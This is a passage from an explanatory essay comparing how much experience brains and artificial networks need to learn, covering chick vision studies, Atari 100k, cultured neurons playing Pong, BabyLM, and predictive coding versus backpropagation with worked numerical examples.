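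The networks and the chicks had only roughly equal amounts of experience. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn chick takes in a new image every tenth of a second and sleeps half the time, which comes to 430,000 images a day, or about three million in a week. The networks had only 80,000 distinct images, about two and a quarter hours of looking at that rate. But they went through them 100 times, for a total of eight million exposures, more than twice as many as the chick had in a week.

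A stronger objection is that the extra layer learned from 11,000 images labeled with the correct object, including images of the object that was unfamiliar to the chick. The chicks were given no labels. Pandey and colleagues also tested a version with no labels at any stage, and it scored significantly above chance. This shows that the networks had learned something useful without labels, but it is a weaker result than matching the chicks.

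### Two hours of Atari

Old Atari games allow comparisons in playing time. The Atari 100k test gives a learning program 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. The human scores also come from people who had two hours to get used to each game, as *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) explains. Researchers usually report results as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{program} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

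so 0 is no better than random play and 1 is as good as the human player. If random play gets 10 points, the person gets 110 and the program gets 160, the program's score is 1.5.

EfficientZero, the program in that 2021 paper, reached human level by this measure across the games as a whole. It learns a model of how the game responds to its moves and uses the model to plan ahead. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) presents BBF, a program that also reached human level. After two hours, BBF played about as well as DQN, an influential program from 2015, did after 256 hours. This is a 128-fold improvement in sample efficiency, and both programs learn by backpropagation.

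An average can hide failures, since scores of 3 in one game and 0.2 in another average 1.6. As of 2023, no program had reached human level in all 26 games without far more than two hours of play. The games outside the usual 26 were also significantly harder, though there was no sign that BBF had become specialised to those 26.

The human players had years of experience that the playing time doesn't include. A 20-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours and already knows that balls bounce, ladders lead upward and skulls probably mean danger. The program starts with random weights and has to learn to interpret the screen in the same two hours. Equal playing time therefore favours the person, which makes the programs' results more impressive.

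### Living neurons playing Pong

In *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*, Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues (2024) connected about a million human or mouse cortical cells to a simple version of Pong. The cells, which had no previous experience of balls, were grown on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, with the choice of electrode giving its position along one axis and the pulse frequency giving its position along the other. Activity in another part of the culture moved the paddle. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a brief, predictable burst of stimulation. When it missed, they received four seconds of random stimulation, then four seconds of rest.

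A 20-minute session had about 70 rallies, so the researchers gave 70 rallies each to three learning programs, DQN, A2C and PPO. All three learn from rewards without building a model of the game. Each program played with three kinds of input, from full images to little more than what the cells received. The cultures' average number of hits per rally rose significantly between the first five minutes and the last fifteen. None of the programs improved significantly on this measure, whatever the input.

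Part of the human cells' advantage came from a poor start. With one kind of input, A2C and PPO hit the ball significantly more often than the human cells did in the first five minutes, and a learner that starts low has more room for relative improvement. But both kinds of culture were ahead of all three programs by the last fifteen minutes, so the poor start doesn't explain the whole result.

The choice of programs is a bigger problem. DQN, A2C and PPO are standard methods, but they aren't designed to learn from 70 rallies. EfficientZero had existed since 2021. Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that model-based methods can be more sample efficient, but leave them for future work. The journal version, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), compares the cultures with the same three programs. The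 researchers tried different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of stored experience, with similar results, so bad settings probably don't explain the difference.

Rallies are also an imperfect measure of experience. A rally ends with a miss, so a worse player gets less experience from 70 rallies than a better one. The experiment shows that cultured neurons can adapt quickly, but not that they learn from less experience than the best artificial networks.

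### What the totals leave out

Brains have structure from birth, which counts of words or images leave out. There is no sensible way to convert evolution into a number of training images, because chicks inherit their ancestors' genes and not their memories. Artificial networks also have built-in structure, because engineers choose their designs after years of trial and error. In the chick study, convolutional networks beat the main vision transformer by 7.3% after training on the same pictures. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the convolutional networks' built-in assumptions about space may explain the difference.

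A child also takes in much more than words. If a child took in images at the rate that Pandey and colleagues assume for newborns, the total would reach almost 800 million by age five. It is less clear how much this extra data helps with language, since blind children also learn to talk. In BabyLM, pictures haven't helped so far. The only entry in the 2025 track for text and images averaged 49.0 on the language tests, compared with 55.8 for the best baseline. One possible reason is that entrants had to use image features already computed by a separate network, rather than train on the pictures directly.

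Children and chicks also choose much of their experience by looking at what interests them, and children can ask questions, whereas most models receive their data in a fixed order. In BabyLM's 2025 round, some models practised writing and got feedback from a larger model. The best of these averaged 54.4, about the same as the 55.4 of an ordinary GPT-2 that only read text. But feedback on a story is a very limited form of choice, so this result is weak evidence about how much a child gains from being able to ask for the name of anything in the room.

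Repetition makes the totals harder still to compare. A BabyLM model that reads 100 million words ten times is exposed to a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once. BabyLM's organisers originally justified unlimited repeats by arguing that people can keep learning from what they remember. Bazin and colleagues object that this assumes a lot about how children learn grammar, without evidence. The model in *The Richness of Experience* gives the idea some support. At the end of each day it went over a limited amount of earlier speech, mostly from recent days, much as a brain may replay memories during sleep. Raviv and colleagues found this replay important for matching the children's progress. Nobody knows how often a child's brain replays what it hears, but if it replayed every word nine times, the 50 million words would become 500 million exposures.

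Finally, a trained language model can learn from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given a made-up word and a short definition, it will usually use the word correctly in the next sentence. An adult who learns a new word this way also relies on years of earlier experience, so it is fairer to compare the trained model with an adult and the untrained model with a newborn. The ability to learn from a prompt takes a lot of data to develop. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM's limits were too tight for this ability to emerge reliably. They cite earlier evidence that the attention patterns behind it appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times the amount of text in the larger track.

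### The gap in each domain

| Task | Experience that the learners shared | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Common grammar | A similar number of words, but more passes for the models | Best model 86%, individual adults about 90% |
| Rare grammar | The same | Models close to chance on forming questions |
| Picking out words | One child's own speech, cleaned up for the model | Similar pace, but the model learned only sounds |
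| Recognising an object | The same virtual chamber | No clear gap, though the networks had labels for the test |
| Atari games | Two hours of play | No gap on average, but programs fell short in some games |
| Pong | About 70 rallies | Cultured neurons ahead of three standard programs |

The size of the gap in Pong is uncertain even for those three programs. They all learned to play well when the researchers extended training with image input to 11,000 rallies, 157 times as many as the cultures had, but they may have caught up with the cultures much earlier.

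The language results can't be converted into a number of extra words a model needs to match a person. On BLiMP, some BabyLM entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which had trained on vastly more text, so the last few points don't simply depend on the amount of data. The gap is clearest in what models still can't do after training on 100 million words, such as form questions reliably or follow what a speaker implies.

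## Whether the learning rule explains the difference in sample efficiency

A child and a language model have different learning rules, but they also differ in structure, experience and what they start out with. Any of these differences could explain why the child needs fewer words. To isolate the effect of the learning rule, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same. They can't do this in a child, so the most direct evidence comes from pairs of artificial networks.

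### How to compare two learning rules

The two networks should have the same design and starting weights, and they should see the same examples in the same order, with the same number of repeats. University of Utah Health's *New Study Uses Neural Networks to Reveal How Experience Shapes Learning* (2026) illustrates why order matters. Mice and artificial networks had to learn to respond only when two signals lasted different lengths of time. Both did better if they had started with a simpler task, and badly structured training led both to make predictable mistakes. The experiment compared kinds of training rather than learning rules, but a test of two rules could easily give a misleading result if one network received better training.

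Each rule also needs its own learning rate, because a rate that suits one may be much too small for the other. Backpropagation only supplies the gradient, so a fair test should pair it with a good method of turning gradients into weight changes.

The result should be the number of different examples that each rule needs to reach the same error $e$:

$$\text{gain}(e) = \frac{n_{\text{backprop}}(e)}{n_{\text{new rule}}(e)}$$

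If backpropagation needs 1,000 examples to reach 10% error and the new rule needs 500, the gain in sample efficiency is a factor of 2. Counting weight updates can give a different answer, because a rule that needs half as many passes through the same 1,000 examples is faster but uses just as much data. The two counts agree only if every update uses a new example.

### Changing the activity before the weights

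In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case that the brain uses a better learning rule than backpropagation. They propose that when the brain gets something wrong, its activity first settles into a pattern consistent with the right answer. The synapses change only afterwards, to make that pattern more likely next time. The researchers call this prospective configuration because the activity anticipates the result of learning.

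Predictive coding networks already work this way. They also make a good test case, because a predictive coding network and an ordinary network with the same weights give the same answer to any input, so any difference in how they learn must come from the learning rule.

#### The bear and the river

In Song and colleagues' example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should expect less sound next time but the same smell of salmon.

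Their network for this has one input (the river), one hidden unit and two outputs (hearing and smell). All three weights start at 1, so both outputs are 1. The targets are 0 for hearing and 1 for smell, and the learning rate is 0.2.

Under backpropagation, the hearing output has an error signal of 1 and the smell output has an error signal of 0, so the hidden unit's error signal is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. The hearing weight therefore falls to 0.8, the smell weight stays at 1, and the weight from the river to the hidden unit falls to 0.8. The hearing output is now 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the smell output is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The bear's expectation of salmon was correct, but the update has weakened it. A second step lowers the smell output to 0.76 before later steps raise it again.

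Under predictive coding, the network holds the outputs at their targets and lets the hidden activation $h$ settle where it minimises

$$E = \tfrac12(h-1)^2 + \tfrac12(0-h)^2 + \tfrac12(1-h)^2$$

The minimum is at $h = 2/3$. At that hidden activation, the network's prediction of the salmon's smell would be 1/3 too low, so the rule raises the smell weight to 1.04. It lowers the hearing weight to 0.91 and the river weight to 0.93. The higher smell weight nearly makes up for the weaker hidden activation.

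| Method | Hearing (target 0) | Smell (target 1) | Target alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 | – |
| Backpropagation, learning rate 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Predictive coding, learning rate 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Predictive coding, learning rate 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Target alignment is the cosine of the angle between the direction the outputs moved and the direction they needed to move. It is 1 if they moved straight toward the target and 0 if they moved at right angles to it. At the same learning rate, predictive coding does less damage to the smell output than backpropagation but also corrects less of the hearing error. The last row is a better comparison because predictive coding corrects about as much of the hearing error there as backpropagation did, with only about a third of the damage to the smell output.

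The damage also depends on hearing and smell sharing a hidden unit. If they had separate hidden units, backpropagation would not change the network's prediction of the salmon's smell, because the smell output's error is zero and no other error would reach its weights.

#### Why settling helps

This effect can't occur in a network with one output. In the two-weight network, predictive coding and backpropagation gave almost the same changes when the error was small. In the bear's network, the changes differ however small the error is, because both outputs influence the same hidden unit. But the difference disappears if the target nudges the outputs very weakly instead of holding them in place. The cortical model in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* has an adjustable nudge strength. With a weak nudge it learns much like backpropagation, and with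 a strong one it learns by pulling activity toward a target.

Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, worked out the effect exactly for networks without nonlinear functions. Let $r$ be the list of target values minus outputs. Changing the weights of layer $l$ moves the outputs in a direction that depends on the weights after that layer, which the table $M_l$ describes. For small steps the outputs move by

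$$\text{backpropagation: } \sum_l c_l\,M_l\,r \qquad\qquad \text{predictive coding: } \sum_l c_l^*\,M_l\,S^{-1}r, \quad\text{where } S = \sum_l M_l$$

The numbers $c_l$ and $c_l^*$ depend on the activations entering each layer, and $S^{-1}$ is the inverse of the table $S$. Ideally the outputs would move in the direction of $r$. Under backpropagation, each $M_l$ changes that direction, and predictive coding counteracts the change with $S^{-1}$. If $c_l^*$ is the same for every layer, the tables $M_l$ add up to $S$ and cancel the inverse completely.

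For the bear, $r$ is (−1, 0). Backpropagation moves the outputs in the proportion −2 to −1, so smell falls half as fast as hearing. Predictive coding moves them in the proportion −7 to −1. Smell still falls because the hidden activation is lower after settling, which makes $c^*$ smaller for the output weights than for the river weight. Raising the learning rate of the output weights by half corrects this, and for small steps the smell output then does not change at all.

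### What the experiments found

Song and colleagues tested the idea on FashionMNIST, a set of 60,000 small training pictures of clothing in ten categories. The networks had four layers with 32 units in each hidden layer, and each rule used its own best learning rate. Predictive coding came out ahead in several situations that an animal might face:

- When the network had to update its weights after every picture, predictive coding learned faster and reached a lower error. Backpropagation depended much more on averaging over a batch.
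- With fewer pictures per category, predictive coding again reached a lower error.
- When training switched back and forth between two sets of five categories every four updates, it forgot less of one set while learning the other.
- When the researchers shuffled the meanings of half the outputs every 64 passes through the data, the advantage was particularly large.

It also did better with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and earned more reward in three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Only the test with fewer pictures directly measures how much a network learns from limited data. The others partly measure speed or resistance to forgetting.

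Song and colleagues chose small networks because large ones reach more than 95% accuracy on FashionMNIST under either rule, which leaves little room for a difference. Their small network has an error of about 12% after an ordinary training run. A brain has an enormous number of synapses, so the results for small networks may not apply to it. Large networks could still learn faster under one rule than the other, even if they end up equally accurate.

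#### Follow-up and scaling tests

Oliviers and colleagues measured target alignment after one update in linear networks with 512 units per layer. Bogacz worked on both this study and the 2024 one, so this isn't an independent replication, but it includes cases that go against predictive coding. The results depend heavily on how the starting weights are set. One scheme keeps activations at about the same size from layer to layer, while the other, the default in a popular software package, lets them shrink with depth.

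| Hidden layers | Starting weights | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep activations the same size | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 12 | Keep activations the same size | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 1 | Let activations shrink | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 12 | Let activations shrink | 0.46 | 0.16 |

The last figure for predictive coding is an average over ten runs that varied widely. With activations that small, some of the $c_l^*$ values become negative, and those layers move the outputs in the wrong direction.

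The comparison also depends on the loss, and all the results above use squared error. With the negative-logarithm loss that most classifiers and language models use, backpropagation had slightly higher alignment than standard predictive coding on handwritten digits (0.98 to 0.95). Fixing the output error before the network settled raised predictive coding's alignment to 1.00 in that network, but didn't help reliably in a deeper and narrower one.

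Oliviers and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks to reproduce images after passing them through a narrow layer. After 250 or 300 updates, predictive coding had a lower error than backpropagation in all 18 settings. In one eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, the error was 0.059 with predictive coding and 0.153 with backpropagation. This is a large difference early in training, but predictive coding took 100 settling steps for each update. On one dataset, the deep networks trained by backpropagation had almost the same error whatever the width of the narrow layer, which suggests that they had barely started to learn. A better optimiser or a different design might have helped them learn.

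Researchers testing predictive coding on harder problems have mostly checked whether it can match backpropagation. According to *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025), the standard version does badly in deeper networks and needs several modifications to match backpropagation. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet pictures. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. The experiment is a big step up in scale, but it measures accuracy after training on the whole dataset, so it doesn't show which method would do better with a tenth of the pictures.

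#### Evidence from people

Song and colleagues also argue that prospective configuration explains how people learn. In one experiment, 24 participants moved a stick to a target while something pushed it off course. The push went one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, participants sometimes felt the push previously paired with blue while the background was red. Afterwards, they moved differently on blue trials.

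Backpropagation couldn't reproduce this in a small model of the task. Without a blue background, the hidden unit for the blue situation has an activation of 0. The gradient for each of its outgoing weights is multiplied by that activation, so those weights can't change. In the predictive coding version, the familiar push first raises the unit's activity, and its outgoing weights can then change.

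This is good evidence that people use feedback to work out what situation they are in before they learn from it. It is weaker evidence about the learning rule, because a network trained by backpropagation could make the same inference if it received the push as an input and had time to process it.

### A better direction can still use backpropagation

Predictive coding's better alignment doesn't come from doing without a backward pass, because natural gradient descent, which uses one, also moves the outputs straight toward their targets. This older method takes the gradient from backpropagation and rescales it to account for how the weights jointly affect the output. Oliviers and colleagues show that a rescaled version of predictive coding makes the same weight changes as natural gradient descent.

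In a linear network, there is an even more direct connection. Once the activity has settled, the quantity that predictive coding reduces is

$$E = \tfrac12\,r^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}r$$

This is a formula in the weights, the input and the target, so a computer can differentiate it with ordinary backpropagation. In the bear example, this changes the river, hearing and smell weights in the proportion −3 to −4 to +2, the same changes that settling gave. The brain might need to settle because it has no other way to find these changes.

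Full natural gradient descent is impractical for large networks because it uses a table with an entry for every pair of weights. Even the digit reader would need 169 million entries, so practical versions rely on approximations. Settling gets some of the same benefit from local signals, which would be valuable in a brain. But an experiment that compares predictive coding only with plain gradient descent can't show that the brain has a learning rule that no method based on backpropagation could match.

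Predictive coding and backpropagation may also reach similar solutions. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (Millidge and Salvatori, 2022) proves that predictive coding converges to points where the gradient of the ordinary loss is zero. Predictive coding could still reach such a point faster, or reach a different one, but the proof gives no general reason to expect a better final result.

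Few other local rules have even this much evidence in their favour. When trained on equal data, the forward-only and brain-inspired methods in earlier sections mostly did no better than backpropagation, and often did much worse. *The brain as a blueprint* still describes backpropagation as the state of the art for training artificial networks.

### Many synapses and little experience

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, has come to think that it may be better than whatever the brain does. His argument depends on the ratio of connections to experience.

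In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2022), Hinton says that a person's eyes come to rest on something about 10 billion times in a lifetime. If each of these fixations is a training example and the brain has 100 trillion synapses, it has 10,000 synapses per example. Hinton tried the same ratio on MNIST, using about half a billion weights for its 60,000 training digits. The network had far more weights than it needed to memorise the digits, yet it learned to recognise new ones. His explanation is that it quickly stopped making mistakes on the training digits, and so stopped changing before it could fit their quirks.

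The experiment shows that backpropagation can cope with a brain-like ratio, but it doesn't compare backpropagation with a brain. In the same interview, Hinton said he was beginning to think that the brain probably doesn't use backpropagation.

Language models have the opposite ratio, with relatively few weights and a huge amount of text. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports a talk in which Hinton said that they have far fewer connections than people but about a thousand times as much knowledge. Hinton (2023) adds in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware".

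These claims are about how much knowledge a network can hold, not how little data it needs. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, a hundredth of the brain's number of synapses, and knows a thousand times as much as a person. It then stores 100,000 times as much per connection. But if it has read 100,000 times as many words as the person has heard, it has learned only a hundredth as much per word. Nobody can really count knowledge like this, and any learner would get less from each extra word in a very large collection of text, because the same facts appear many times. Still, the example shows that backpropagation could be better than the brain at storing knowledge and worse at learning from limited data.

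Hinton also attributes the models' greater knowledge partly to how they share what they learn. Thousands of identical copies can each learn from different data and then average their weight changes, so each copy benefits from all the others' experience. People can share experience only slowly, through language. Sharing among copies has little to do with sample efficiency, because it increases the total number of examples without reducing the number needed.

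The ratio of weights to text may account for part of the gap. A network with few weights and abundant text has to compress what it learns, while a network with many weights and little text has room to learn as much as possible from each example. Kim and colleagues' experiments with a fixed amount of text partly support this, because larger networks did better once weight decay was strong enough. But their largest network had only seven weights per token, far below 10,000, and the limit they predicted for a single network suggests that adding weights would close only part of the gap.

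### Fast storage and slow learning

The brain may need few examples because it has more than one learning system. When brain damage destroys the hippocampus and nearby areas, people lose recent memories but keep old ones. To explain this, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) suggest in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* that the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly and then reactivates it in the neocortex many times. In their account, the neocortex changes a little with each reactivation, and other memories are reactivated in between.

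An example shows why the slow part has to learn slowly, or at least mix old and new examples. A single unit predicts whether a bird can fly from three weighted inputs ("bird", "robin" and "penguin"). All the weights start at 0. A robin turns on the first two inputs, and its target is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, one gradient step raises both weights to 0.5, and the prediction is right. A penguin turns on "bird" and "penguin", so the unit predicts 0.5 when the target is 0. One step lowers both weights by 0.25, which corrects the penguin's prediction but reduces the robin's to 0.75.

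If the learner then replays the robin, its prediction for the robin returns to 1 and its prediction for the penguin rises only to 0.125. Each further round divides the remaining errors by four, so the unit soon gets both birds right from one real example of each. The learning rule is ordinary gradient descent throughout, and the saving in real experience comes from having stored the robin example.

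Plateau-driven learning in the hippocampus, which can create a place field after a single event, would suit the fast part of such a system. O'Reilly, a co-author of the 1995 paper, describes this kind of learning as a quick and mostly temporary way to read information out of representations that develop more slowly. He also believes that the neocortex approximates backpropagation. If so, the brain could be more sample-efficient than artificial networks while using much the same rule for its slow learning.

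Artificial networks can replay experience too. In Song and colleagues' control tasks, both networks replayed from a store of up to 50,000 past moves. This is the right way to test a learning rule, because replay helps both networks equally. *Neuroscience-Inspired Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (2025) compared the two rules in networks that generated their own replay, and found that predictive coding retained old tasks 15.3% better on average but took more computation per example. The rule may therefore add to the benefit of replay, but having replay at all could make a much larger difference.

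### Structure from evolution

Brains also start with structure that no individual had to learn, but the size of the genome limits how detailed that structure can be. Kerstjens and Zador, in *Could a computer scientist build a brain?*, put the human genome at about 1 gigabyte, which is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. That is one bit for every 12,500 of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. So evolution can't have given a newborn anything like the finished weights of a language model.

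Short instructions can still save a lot of learning. A convolutional network applies the same small group of weights at every position in an image, so what it learns about an edge in one corner works everywhere. A programmer can specify this in a few lines. A network without shared weights has to learn about the edge separately in many places, so it will need more images whatever learning rule it uses. The genome could contain many instructions of this kind, including ones that direct a baby's attention to faces or voices and so affect which examples the baby learns from.

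Changes to the design and training of artificial networks have produced large gains in sample efficiency without a new learning rule. BBF, for example, achieved a 128-fold improvement over DQN at Atari games. Researchers have yet to show a comparable gain from changing the rule alone.

### Learning from a prompt

A trained language model can pick up a new word from one sentence, which anyone who argues that backpropagation makes networks slow learners has to explain. Backpropagation trained the network, but the model learns the word during the forward pass. It may need no more examples than an adult reading the same definition. Comparing the two by counting the gradient steps needed to put the word into the model's weights would be a mistake.

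One weakness of this reply is that a model usually loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless someone adds the text back or trains on it, while an adult can remember the word next year. The other is that ordinary language models have no automatic equivalent of the process in McClelland and colleagues' theory that moves memories from the fast store to the slow one.

The other weakness is that models develop this ability only after training on far more words than a child hears. In-context learning therefore shows that backpropagation can produce a fast learner, but it doesn't explain why this takes so much text. Children might need less because evolution supplied part of what models have to learn, or because they have a better learning rule. We can't tell which from how fast a learner is at new tasks.

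### What a network gains by skipping the backward pass

A method can learn from fewer examples than backpropagation only if it changes the weights in a better direction. Real-time recurrent learning computes the same gradient as backpropagation, and random nudges give a noisier estimate of it, so neither should reduce the number of examples needed. The bear example shows that a better direction can exist, but a backward pass can compute that direction too.

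Saving memory could improve sample efficiency indirectly. A researcher who doesn't have to store activations might use the freed memory to train a larger network, which can learn more from limited text, though checkpointing would also free memory. If the learning rule used less energy, the researcher could use the saved energy for more replay, or to train more networks and average their outputs.

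Delay is different because it can affect which experiences a learner has. A network trained in batches of 32 can't use anything from the first example to deal with the next 31. If those are pictures in a fixed dataset, the order hardly matters. But an animal that has just eaten a poisonous berry needs to change its behavior before it finds the next one, and a learner that keeps repeating a mistake collects less useful data. Learning immediately can therefore reduce the number of samples a learner needs when its own actions determine what it sees.

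A computer can get this benefit by running backpropagation after every example. Song and colleagues did that in their online test, and backpropagation still learned more slowly than predictive coding. But predictive coding took more time per update, because its activity usually needed about 60 steps to settle first, while backpropagation would have needed only one backward pass.
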